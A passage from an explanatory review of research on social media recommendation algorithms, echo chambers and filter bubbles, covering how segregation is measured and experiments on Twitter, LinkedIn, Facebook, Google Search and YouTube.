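Two other early studies found that suggestions made people's connections more varied. According to Zhang and colleagues, several algorithms reduced homophily in an experiment on SocialBlue, IBM's internal social network. Employees accepted friend-of-friend suggestions most often but interacted least with the people they added that way. On Flickr and Tumblr, the links that users formed through recommendations were more diverse than those they formed on their own. Neither result is about politics, and the SocialBlue users already shared an employer.

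The most detailed study of political suggestions is *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024), an audit of Twitter's "Who to follow" box during the US midterm elections of autumn 2022. The researchers created 20 automated accounts, four for each of five close Senate races. Each account began by following one candidate. Half then followed everyone Twitter suggested, four to six accounts at a time, twice a day. The other half instead followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers also sampled 928 real followers of the same candidates.

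| First account followed | Followed Twitter's suggestions | Followed people whom contacts retweeted | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat (share of contacts who lean left) | 41% | 51% | 47% |
| Republican (share of contacts who lean right) | 20% | 79% | 43% |

Twitter's suggestions produced the least partisan networks, especially for accounts that began with a Republican. Two of those accounts eventually followed more left-leaning accounts than right-leaning ones. But the suggested accounts were also more closely connected, with about 18% of the possible links between them present, compared with 7% to 13% for accounts found through retweets. A researcher who looked only at the links would have mistaken the least partisan networks for the strongest echo chambers.

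How an account chose its contacts also affected how much misinformation it could see. Among accounts that began by following a Republican, 0.21% of the posts available in election week were about false or misleading claims about the election if the account chose contacts from Twitter's suggestions, compared with 0.74% if it chose people its contacts had retweeted. The figure for real followers of the Republican candidates was 0.62%. The method made little difference for accounts that began by following a Democrat.

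These results count against the idea that suggestions alone built Twitter's partisan networks. Real followers ended up between the two sets of automated accounts, as they would if they took some suggestions and found other accounts through people they trusted. But the audit used only five accounts of each kind, and Twitter suspended one. The accounts didn't like, reply or post, so Twitter had far less information about them than it has about an active user. The audit also took place before most of the changes that followed Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022. X's algorithmic feed has itself led users to follow political activists, so the suggestion box isn't the only influence on whom people follow there.

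### Weak ties and jobs

The largest experiments on link recommendation took place on LinkedIn, which randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of its "People You May Know" algorithm between 2015 and 2019. Some versions suggested more strong ties and others more weak ones. Members created about two billion new connections during the experiments and started 600,000 new jobs.

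One measure of a tie's strength was the overlap between two members' networks:

strength = mutual connections / (A's connections + B's connections − mutual connections − 2)

If two members each have 100 connections and share ten, the strength of their tie is 10/(100 + 100 − 10 − 2), or about 0.05. The 2 is subtracted to exclude the two members themselves. A new connection counted as having led to a job if one member later joined the other's company, provided that the other had worked there at least a year earlier and the two had been connected for at least a year.

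Weaker ties led to more job moves than strong ones, but the most useful contacts had a few mutual connections with the member rather than none. When tie strength was measured by how often people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that acquaintances are good sources of jobs because they hear about different vacancies than close friends do. LinkedIn's random assignment made it possible to test this without confusing the effect of contacts with the effect of being sociable or ambitious.

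Weak ties increased job moves in more digital industries, while strong ties did so in less digital ones. A software developer may therefore gain from suggestions to connect with people they barely know, and someone in a trade that relies less on computers may do better with suggestions of people they know well. The experiments measured job outcomes, so they don't show whether the same suggestions would make political contact more varied.

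### Groups and whom they serve

Suggested groups build communities faster than suggested accounts do, because a newcomer reaches all of a group's members with one click. In June 2017 Mark Zuckerberg gave Facebook a new mission, to "give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together". About 100 million people then belonged to groups that the company considered very meaningful to them, and Zuckerberg wanted to raise that number to a billion. Facebook had begun to use AI to suggest groups, and Zuckerberg said this had helped 50% more people join meaningful communities in its first six months.

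In May 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a 2016 internal presentation by Facebook researchers, which stated that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools. This is a share of joins to extremist groups, not of all recommendations or users. Some of those people would have found the group anyway, through a search or a friend. It would also help to know the figure for ordinary groups. If 64% of joins to gardening groups came from the same tools, the software was not favouring extremist groups in particular, although it still led to most of the joins to them.

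People with a rare condition or an unpopular identity can find great relief in a narrow community. In a 2012 survey of 221 people with epilepsy who used the website PatientsLikeMe, 30% had known nobody else with epilepsy they could talk to before they joined. Of these, 63% had since found at least one person. A 2013 survey by GLSEN, an American organisation that campaigns for LGBT pupils, found that half of LGBT teenagers had a close friend they knew only online, compared with 19% of other teenagers. Someone in a small town may have no similar group nearby, so an online group adds contact without replacing any.

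Neither survey measured recommendations, and people disappointed by a patient website were less likely to still be using it when the survey was run. But a patient who doesn't know the name of their condition, or a teenager afraid to search for theirs, may depend on a suggestion to find others who have it.

A close community can also encourage its members to harm themselves. People take up some behaviours only after several contacts have done so, which researchers call complex contagion. Joining a protest is one example, and an extreme diet may be another. *Modeling Link Recommendations as a Network Growth Mechanism* finds in simulations that such behaviours spread best when recommendations are moderately strong and much less when they are very strong. Presumably, tight clusters give people repeated encouragement to take up a behaviour, but clusters with few outside ties keep it from spreading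 further. Such encouragement may help someone in a support group keep taking their medicine, but it is dangerous in a group that treats starvation as an achievement.

In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up TikTok accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds in four countries. Its researchers paused on videos about body image and mental health and liked them. TikTok recommended content about suicide to one account within 2.6 minutes and content about eating disorders to another within eight minutes. Accounts with "loseweight" in their usernames received 12 times as many videos about self-harm and suicide as the others, though the count included some videos about recovery. TikTok objected that the accounts did not behave like real users, but real teenagers with an eating disorder may well linger on such videos.

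In 2024 the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar created a private network of fake Instagram profiles, some of them aged 13. The profiles shared 85 increasingly severe posts about self-harm, and Instagram removed none of the posts in a month. After one 13-year-old's profile connected with a member of the network, Instagram suggested the other members too. An algorithm based on mutual friends would do the same with any close circle, whatever its members have in common. The test was small, and the researchers designed it to look for a failure, so it can't show how many real teenagers receive such suggestions.

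Platforms struggle to block harmful groups without losing helpful ones. In September 2020, during the pandemic, Facebook stopped recommending health groups so that people would get information from more reliable sources. Members could still invite friends, and anyone could search for a group by name. But the rule applied to groups for patients as well as groups that promoted false cures, and it was most likely to affect people who had just received a diagnosis and did not yet know what to search for.

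## How narrow people's exposure is, and how it is measured

People can miss posts from accounts they follow, either because the feed doesn't show them or because they scroll past. Whether someone follows like-minded or varied accounts therefore doesn't prove how narrow their reading is. Researchers measure narrowness in several ways, which often give different results for the same people.

### Three kinds of measure

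Economists borrowed the *isolation index* from research on racial segregation. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) applied it to news in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*. They define a person's conservative exposure as the conservative share of a site's audience, averaged over the sites that person visits. The index is the average conservative exposure of conservatives minus that of liberals.

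Suppose there are only two news sites. One gets 80 visits from conservatives and 20 from liberals, and the other gets 20 from conservatives and 80 from liberals.

- Conservatives' average exposure is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.
- Liberals' average exposure is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%.
- The index is 68 − 32 = 36 percentage points.

The index would be 0 if both groups divided their visits between the sites in the same way, and 100 if they never used the same site. It also measures how much contact the groups lose. If each visitor met a random visitor to the same site, 32% of the meetings would be between a conservative and a liberal, compared with 50% if everyone used a single site. Segregation therefore reduces meetings between the two groups by 36%.

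A simpler measure is the like-minded share, the proportion of what someone sees that comes from their own side. It is easier to picture than the isolation index, but it depends on how big each side is. In a town where 80% of people are conservative and everybody reads the same newspaper, the isolation index is 0, but the paper's audience is 80% like-minded for conservatives and 20% for liberals.

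Measures of network clustering use the ties between people, not what they read. The EI index subtracts the number of ties within groups from the number between groups and divides by the total. It runs from −1, when all ties are within groups, to 1, when none are. In the example of Maya's town, where people had eight friends who supported their own football club and two who supported the other, the index is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. Modularity is the share of ties within groups minus the share expected by chance, so in Maya's town it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

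Network measures became popular partly because Twitter used to let academics download data on follows and reposts for free. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in these measures. Researchers often infer people's politics from the accounts they follow, then report that people follow accounts that share their politics, so the method itself produces part of the result.

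All these measures are based on political sides, so they miss other kinds of narrowing. In *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "tunnel vision" for discussion that settles on a few aspects of an issue. For example, supporters and opponents of a new dam might argue with each other every day, but only about its cost.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

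The result depends, first of all, on whether researchers count what people could see, what they saw or what they clicked. Facebook (2015) published figures for American users who described themselves as liberal or conservative:

| What the figure counts | Share from the other political side |
|---|---|
| Friends | 23% |
| Hard news that friends shared | 29.5% |
| Hard news seen in the feed | 28.9% |
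| Hard news clicked | 24.9% |

These users seem more cut off when judged only by their friendships than when judged by their feeds. The figure presumably rises between the first two rows because like-minded friends also share some articles that appeal to the other side.

The result also depends on whether researchers classify whole outlets or single stories. Suppose the two sites in the worked example become two sections of one site. Everyone reads the same articles as before, but the index for outlets falls from 36 to 0.

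*Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar on social media. It covers what 1.6 million Twitter accounts linked to voter records shared in 2017 and 2018, and what Facebook users shared and saw between 2017 and 2021. Outlets with apparently moderate audiences often published some stories that circulated mainly among Democrats and others that circulated mainly among Republicans. Readers no longer have to take a whole newspaper, so partisans can pick the stories that suit them from any outlet, just as Taylor Swift's fans do when they share a story about her from the sports network ESPN. Measures based on outlets may therefore "mistake heterogeneity for moderation".

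A person's use of one platform may differ greatly from their use of all media. Even within Twitter, one study found that Catalan members of parliament formed separate camps in their network of relations but not in their retweets.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies of echo chambers on social media, published up to the end of 2023, to find out how much such choices explain. Seventy-six supported the idea that echo chambers exist, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Studies that analysed networks with data from platforms usually found echo chambers, while surveys of everything people read and watched, including newspapers and television, usually did not.

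The count of 76 to 26 is weaker evidence than it looks. In many of the studies, researchers chose groups that already disagreed, such as supporters and opponents of vaccination, or collected data around an election. Most of the studies examined Twitter or Facebook, and only seven of the studies that used platform data compared platforms. The search also required the phrase "echo chamber" or "filter bubble", so it would have missed a study that measured segregation without using either phrase.

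Researchers sometimes use "filter bubble" to mean different things. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 studies and found three meanings. Some researchers measured whether recommendations were narrow, some whether people's clicks and viewing became narrower, and some whether people's tastes or opinions hardened. The experiments with feedback loops differ in the same way. Barlacchi and colleagues measured what simulated shoppers bought, while Jiang and colleagues measured what a simulated user came to like. One kind of narrowing may not lead to another, since a user can ignore narrow recommendations. Albert and colleagues chose their 40 studies to cover as many approaches as possible, so the sample can't show which meaning is most common.

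### What people read before feeds took over

The first large measurements covered news websites. Gentzkow and Shapiro combined 2009 audience figures for 119 American news and opinion sites with a survey of the visitors' politics. The average conservative's exposure was 60.6% conservative and the average liberal's was 53.1%. Their index is the difference between the two, 7.5 points. They calculated the same index for older media and for people's acquaintances, using data from 2006 to 2008.

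| Source of news or contact | Isolation index (points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| News websites | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| People at work | 16.8 |
| Neighbours | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

In the random meetings described above, 45% of encounters on news sites would have crossed political lines, compared with 49% if everyone had used one site. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that without the internet, the index for all media combined would have been 3.8 instead of 4.9. The Benton Institute quotes slightly different figures, 4.1 instead of 5.1. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found no sign that online segregation had grown between 2004 and 2008.

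The index was low for two reasons. More than half of all visits went to four big sites with mixed audiences (Yahoo! News, AOL News, msnbc.com and cnn.com), and people who used partisan sites also used other sites. For example, visitors to the website of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times* site.

The comparison with friends and family is less reliable because it depends on respondents' reports of how many strongly liberal and strongly conservative people they knew. Leaving out acquaintances with milder views may make personal networks look more divided than they are. The figures for news sites probably understate how divided audiences are, because they are calculated as if everything on a site had the same audience.

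A few years later, Flaxman, Goel and Rao studied browsing records collected through a toolbar for Microsoft's Bing search engine. Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that search engines and links on social media can increase the ideological distance between the news that different people see. But in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues cite it as evidence that people online also come across opposing views by chance.

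Two people's reading can grow further apart even as each reads more from the opposing side. Suppose both read only the same centrist site, so there is no distance between them and neither reads anything partisan. If one starts getting eight articles in ten from the left and two from the right, and the other does the reverse, the distance between them grows, but each now reads more from the other side than before.

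Guess also tracked Americans' browsing and found a "remarkable degree of balance", as quoted by the Reuters Institute. By the mid-2010s, the browsing evidence gave little support to the idea that most Americans were cut off from opposing political views. But these studies recorded website visits, so they could show little of what people saw while scrolling through an app.

### Political news on Facebook

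The largest study of a feed is *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), which used combined data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. It compared the political news that people could have seen, because a friend, page or group had posted it, with what appeared in their feeds and what they engaged with. Ideological segregation was already high in the news people could have seen, higher in what appeared in their feeds, and highest in what they engaged with.

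Conservatives made up almost the entire audience for a substantial part of the news, and there was no equivalent part with an almost entirely liberal audience. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false were in the part seen mainly by conservatives.

Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher who worked on the company's 2015 study, objected to part of this in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). The rise between what people could have seen and what they saw appeared when the researchers classified news by outlet. Messing argued that there was no meaningful rise for users as a whole when the researchers classified each link separately.

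González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure hid changes in opposite directions. Segregation rose between what people could have seen and what they saw when friends or pages posted the links, but fell a great deal when the links were posted in groups. It also rose among people with a strong interest in politics. Both sides were describing the same data, and each had a chart that supported its position.

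They agreed that segregation is much higher when measured by link than by outlet, which matters more for judging older research. YouTube, for example, hosts both far-left and far-right videos, so as an outlet it looks moderate. In a longer essay, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing called the difference "huge" and admitted having underestimated it. González-Bailón and colleagues had also warned that studies of outlets, which include nearly all the browsing studies, probably understate segregation, perhaps substantially.

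Facebook users' news was also growing more divided before 2020. Fraxanet and colleagues followed Americans' engagement with 1,231 news outlets on Facebook from January 2017 to December 2020. The gap between the outlets that liberals and conservatives engaged with widened in two distinct shifts. Total engagement with news rose during one shift and fell during the other, so the gap did not depend on people reading more news. But the data include only total clicks and shares, not how many people made them. If moderate users lost interest and partisans stayed, the gap would widen even if the partisans kept reading the same news.

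### Neighbours, other countries and short videos

People's exposure online may be narrow but still broader than their exposure offline. In *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025) matched about 950,000 Twitter users to American voter records. For each user, they calculated the share of the 1,000 nearest voters who belonged to the user's party, and the same share among the accounts the user followed. Both Democrats and Republicans were more surrounded by their own party at home than on Twitter. Only older Republicans were more isolated online than at home. Democrats were more isolated than Republicans in both places.

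The result agrees with Gentzkow and Shapiro's figure for neighbours, but it uses a different measure. Brown and colleagues define isolation as a like-minded share, so it is high for anyone who lives in a one-party area. They also had to assume that a neighbour and a followed account count equally, though someone may never discuss politics with the people next door and read a favourite commentator ten times a day. The study describes whom people followed on Twitter in early 2023, not what X shows them now.

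Most of this evidence is American, and the United States is unusual. The Reuters Institute describes a 2020 survey in seven countries that counted people who used only news sources with left-leaning audiences, or only ones with right-leaning audiences. By this definition, about 2% of people in the United Kingdom were in a left-leaning echo chamber and 5% in a right-leaning one. In most of the other countries, around 5% of people used only sources whose audiences leaned one way, compared with more than 10% in the United States. In all seven countries, many more people regularly read no online news.

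Recorded browsing gives similar figures. During the 2019 British election, 2% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters were in echo chambers online. In a study of Israel's 2013 election, the share was 3%. One likely reason for these low shares is that public broadcasters such as the BBC attract people of all parties. Hartmann and colleagues found more evidence of echo chambers in American research than in research from Germany, France or the Netherlands, though British studies resembled the American ones.

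Measures of exposure designed for two parties are hard to apply in countries with several. If a Green voter in Germany reads a newspaper popular with Social Democrats, researchers could count that as either like-minded or cross-cutting exposure. Grouping parties into left and right solves this problem only where the left-right division is the one people care about.

In *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026) surveyed 451 Facebook users in Romania before an election in spring 2025 and asked whether they were "sovereigntist" or pro-Western. The largest group they identified consisted of younger people who knew a good deal about how algorithms choose posts but also reported strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

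Opariuc-Dan and colleagues conclude that algorithms may create an illusion of diversity. Their survey can't show this, because it asked people how varied their feeds seemed and did not record what was in them. Respondents were volunteers, and only about 7% of those who opened the questionnaire finished it. The researchers dropped a planned set of questions on exposure to echo chambers because the answers in a pilot test were inconsistent, which may mean that people don't know how one-sided their feeds are.

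In the studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues, Facebook users were generally more segregated than Reddit users, who choose forums by subject. On the Chinese platform Weibo, reposting was associated with polarisation, while commenting brought people closer to agreement, so a study of reposts alone would have been misleading.

The biggest gap in the research is short video. Hartmann and colleagues found only a few studies of it, since TikTok and Instagram give researchers little access and videos are harder to analyse than links. Gao and colleagues studied TikTok, its Chinese sister app Douyin and the Chinese video site Bilibili, and found that the feeds encouraged people to watch what they already agreed with and to cluster with similar users, though not equally in every culture. Measures based on whom people follow suited Twitter in 2015, but they reveal little about exposure on an app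 that mostly shows videos by strangers.

### The people an average hides

Two very different societies can have the same index. Suppose 100 readers, half of them conservative, make one visit each. If 90 use a site with an evenly mixed audience and the other ten use sites that only their own side visits, the index is 10 points, and a tenth of the readers never meet the other side. The index is also about 10 points if all 100 use one of two sites, one with an audience that is 66% conservative and the other with an audience that is 34% conservative, but then everyone often meets the other side.

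The index counts visits, so more active people affect it more. If the ten isolated readers make five visits each instead of one, the index rises from 10 to 36 points, although nobody has changed sites. A high index for a platform may therefore mean that most users are fairly isolated or that a few isolated users are very active.

Even the browsing data contained signs of such a minority. Half of the people whom Gentzkow and Shapiro tracked had a conservative exposure between 51% and 61%. Someone who read only the Fox News site would have had an exposure of 88%, higher than that of 99% of people. Yet the index was 21.3 points for sites outside the 50 largest, compared with 6.2 for the ten largest. The calculation excluded the very smallest sites because too few of their visitors had taken part in the survey.

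A small minority also produces much of what everyone else sees on social media. Green and colleagues note that a few accounts do the vast majority of the sharing, and that people who post about politics are more partisan than those who don't. A user who follows several people who post about politics may therefore get one-sided news without being especially partisan.

Researchers disagree about whether political interest protects people from echo chambers. Surveys have found that politically engaged people use more kinds of media and are less likely to be in an echo chamber, but studies of platform data have found that the most active users are the most segregated. Both findings may describe the same people. A keen partisan might read six newspapers and watch the evening news, but repost only articles that help their own side. A survey would record the newspapers this person reads, while a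 network study would record the reposts.

### Are echo chambers rare?

The Reuters Institute concludes that echo chambers are much less common than people assume. It counts people as being in an echo chamber only if they are cut off from other views across all the media they use. This definition is reasonable, but it is part of the reason the institute finds so few.

Survey error can't fully explain such low estimates, because the British figures from recorded browsing are about as low as those from surveys. Sceptics say the surveys are unreliable because people forget what they have read, and some claim to read more widely than they do.

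The objection about outlets is harder to answer because both methods classify news by outlet. A person who sees only the mainstream newspaper stories that favor their own party would still count as having balanced exposure. Browsing records also miss most of what happens inside apps, where Green and colleagues found stories separating by party. The low figures could therefore be too low, and nobody has measured by how much.

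The evidence from Facebook has the opposite limitation. Segregation there is high when measured by link, and Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that much of what people saw came from like-minded sources. But this evidence covers only one platform, and González-Bailón and colleagues studied only political news, which many users rarely see. A feed with very one-sided political content can still consist mostly of posts about other subjects, such as recipes, football and family.

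Complete isolation therefore seems rare, even in the United States, where it is most common. One-sided political news within a feed is much more common, and studies of outlets have understated it. Even if only one per cent of the Facebook users in the 2020 study were completely isolated, that would be about two million Americans, and if they post more than everyone else, their influence would extend well beyond their own feeds.

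## Separating the algorithm's effect from users' choices

One-sided political news may fill a feed because the user prefers it, because the ranking software favours it, or both. The two causes are hard to separate because users choose from what the software shows them, and those choices affect what it shows them next.

Counting clicks on recommendations can overstate a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes shoppers who visit Amazon for winter gloves and click on a recommended hat. Analysts had used counts of such clicks to estimate that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a website's activity. But someone who needs gloves may well need a hat, and might have searched for one anyway. To measure the recommender's effect, we need to know what the shopper would have done without it.

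### Why the shares of blame don't add up

Suppose a user's friends share 100 political stories from each side, and the user clicks 20% of the stories from their own side and 16% of those from the other. If the feed shows everything, they click 20 stories from their own side and 16 from the other, so 44% of what they read comes from the other side. If the algorithm responds to this pattern by showing only 80 of the other side's stories, the user clicks about 13 of them, and the other side's share falls to 39%.

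A user with no preference would have read 50% from each side, so the total loss is 11 percentage points. Removing the software restores about 5 of them. Removing the preference restores all 11, because the software would then have nothing to learn. It is therefore true both that the algorithm caused about half the narrowing and that the user's taste caused all of it. The first figure is the one a government needs when considering a ban on ranked feeds, and the second is the one a teacher needs when trying to get pupils to read more widely.

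Facebook wrote in 2015 that the contents of its feed "reflect those diverse views" that people's friends hold. There is a good case for this. People sorted themselves politically before feeds existed, and Gentzkow and Shapiro found far more political segregation among trusted friends than among visitors to news websites. If the software only reflects existing tastes, people should narrow their reading at least as much when they choose for themselves, and removing the software should change little. Several studies have found one of these two results.

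Algorithms may shape users' choices partly because people can't click a post they never see. Small differences in what the software shows can also build up, as in the example of the two-topic feed. Over the years, people follow accounts and join groups that the software suggested, and the software then uses those ties to rank posts as if users had formed them unaided. If this is right, changing the recommendations should change what people watch even when their tastes stay the same, and some effects should remain after the algorithm is gone. There is good evidence for the first prediction and newer, less certain evidence for the second.

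### Ranking against clicking on Facebook

The best-known attempt to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), the source of the company's 2015 figures on shared, seen and clicked news. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, all Facebook employees, followed 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles over six months. They looked at hard news, such as stories about politics and world affairs, and called a story cross-cutting if most of the people who shared it belonged to the other political side.

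| Measure | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of hard news, if it came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of hard news from friends | 24% | 35% |
| How much less likely cross-cutting stories were to appear in the feed than like-minded ones | 8% | 5% |
| How much less likely users were to click cross-cutting stories than like-minded ones | 6% | 17% |

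Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did. This was clearly true for conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm's ranking had a slightly larger effect than users' choices about what to click.

For liberals, having like-minded friends mattered much more than the feed's ranking or their own clicks. Bakshy and colleagues called the make-up of friend networks the most important factor overall, but did not count it as an effect of the algorithm. However, Facebook's software had been suggesting friends for years, so it may have caused some of this narrowing or reduced it.

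The study drew angry criticism. In Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan objected that ranking and clicking are not competing causes, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. Comparing them is like comparing the dangers of smoking and coal mining in a study of coal miners who smoke. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar point, quoted by Fortune (2015), about a restaurant that adds french fries to its menu. A customer asks how much trans fat the fries contain and is told only that the hamburgers have always contained some. People have always preferred agreeable news, but ranking was new, and by Facebook's own figures it narrowed what they saw slightly further.

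Part of the algorithm's influence is also missing from both figures. A link at the top of the feed was about 10–15% more likely to get a click than the same link in 40th place. Bakshy and colleagues counted a story as seen wherever it appeared on screen, and adjusted the click rates for position. If the algorithm tended to put cross-cutting stories lower down, some of the attention those stories lost as a result would not be counted under either ranking or choice.

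Sandvig also calculated that the study covered only about 4% of Facebook users, because few people state their politics on their profiles in terms researchers can classify. Those who do may well treat political news differently from other users. The version released online in May 2015 claimed to "conclusively establish" that choices mattered more, but the version printed in June limited that conclusion to "the population under study here".

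The baseline is another difficulty, because Bakshy and colleagues compared the ranked feed with all the hard news stories that a user's friends shared. Fewer than a quarter of those stories ever reached the user's screen, and hardly anyone could have finished them all. The researchers did not test what a chronological feed would have shown.

### Search results and the links people follow

Google Search also ranks news, but in response to what the user types. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) asked several hundred Americans to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The extension saved the results Google showed them. The researchers compared these results with the links participants clicked on and with the news sites they visited across all their browsing.

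Each news site's score ranges from −1, if only Democrats shared its stories on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the difference between the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| What the researchers measured | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News links people followed from the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites visited in all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

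In 2020 the difference in results was about the size of the gap between the scores of the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The difference in overall browsing was closer to the gap between Fox News and the more partisan site Breitbart. Strong Republicans also visited more unreliable news sites than strong Democrats did, although Google had not shown them more of these sites.

Most of the small difference in Google's results disappeared once Robertson and colleagues accounted for people's ages, other characteristics and search terms. Someone who searches for "border invasion" will get different articles from someone who searches for "refugee rights", even if the search engine has no data about either of them. Robertson and colleagues therefore found little sign of a filter bubble. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) similarly found that news sites' visitors had more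 varied politics when they arrived through Google than when they came by other routes.

The figures for all browsing are a less certain measure of choice because they include articles that people reached through Facebook and other platforms, where software had already selected what they saw. Robertson and colleagues also had data only on volunteers' desktop browsing, and they scored whole sites rather than individual stories.

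### Bots that stop choosing

In 2018 and 2019, articles in the *New York Times* popularised the idea that YouTube's recommendations turn ordinary viewers into extremists. Viewing records can't show whether this is true, because they include what people watched but not what they would have watched without recommendations. Earlier experiments with automated accounts recorded what YouTube recommended to an invented viewer, but had no real viewer to compare it with.

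In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined the two. They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans, 93 of whom watched mainly far-right news. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three only followed recommendations. The first of these always clicked the top sidebar suggestion, the second picked from the sidebar at random, and the third picked from the homepage at random.

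On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and larger for people with more far-right news in their viewing history. Results were similar for people who watched mainly far-left videos. The bots' viewing also did not become steadily more extreme, although it should have if the recommender were leading them towards fringe videos.

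In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to videos that a centrist viewer had watched. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right suggestions after 90 centrist videos. Its average suggestion also took longer to become moderate when the far-right history was long.

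Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that the recommender pushes passive viewers to extremes, at least since 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce what it calls borderline content. They are weaker evidence about where the preferences came from. When the real person's viewing was more partisan than the bot's, the researchers attributed the difference to preference. But that person had already been using YouTube, and may have discovered a favourite channel through a recommendation a year earlier.

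A bot that clicks at random does not behave like a partisan. Suppose a sidebar offers 29 moderate videos and one extreme video. The bot will probably watch a moderate one, while a viewer already inclined to extremes may pick the extreme one. The list would be moderate on average but still lead that viewer to a video they would never have found alone.

The experiment also had practical limits. The bots watched for half as long as the people had and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The histories came only from desktop computers, and the researchers gave every video on a channel the same political score.

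### Giving YouTube a different history

Hosseinmardi's team kept YouTube's information about the viewer the same but removed the viewer's choices. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) instead changed the information YouTube had about real viewers, who remained free to choose what to watch.

The 1,188 people in the main analysis had installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes for two weeks. Users didn't watch these videos, but YouTube recorded them in their history. A quarter of the videos came from left-leaning channels, half from centrist channels and a quarter from right-leaning channels. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a third group saw no change.

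In the first group, news rose from 8% to 16% of YouTube's recommendations and from 4.5% to 19% of the videos people watched. The banner had no measurable effect on viewing. In the week after the extension stopped playing videos, the first group still watched more news than the comparison group, but by a much smaller margin. Recommendations that only reflected fixed tastes could not have produced this result. People's interest in news was presumably the same as before, and they watched more of it because they were shown more.

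Yu and colleagues also used daily records to compare how much recommendations affect viewing with how much viewing affects recommendations. When news's share of recommendations rose by 1 percentage point, its share of viewing rose by 0.16 points. When its share of viewing rose by 1 point, its share of recommendations rose by only 0.02 points, so the first effect was about eight times as large. This ratio is less certain than the main result because it relies partly on day-to-day changes that were not randomly assigned. It also concerns how much news people watched, not which side the news favoured.

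The evidence suggests that viewers' own choices contribute to the political slant of what they watch. Yu and colleagues scored videos on a scale where 0 is politically neutral and positive numbers are conservative. Before the experiment, the news and political videos that YouTube recommended to very conservative users had an average score of 0.35, while those they watched averaged 0.59. The balanced history later lowered these averages to 0.24 and 0.46. Viewing moved towards the centre along with the recommendations, but these users still chose videos that were, on average, more conservative than those YouTube recommended.

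This may explain why studies of YouTube seem to disagree about whether the algorithm or the user has more influence on what people watch. The algorithm can strongly influence whether a football fan sees any news at all, while the fan's own politics has more influence on which news they click.

### Switching the algorithm off

Another approach is to remove the algorithm, as Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They randomly assigned users who had agreed to take part to either a chronological feed or the normal one for three months. The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation over issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

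Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed what people saw considerably. On Facebook, they saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which suggests that the algorithm had been narrowing their feeds somewhat. But they also saw 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. They spent much less time on both Facebook and Instagram. Yet the researchers found no significant change in opinion polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other important attitudes.

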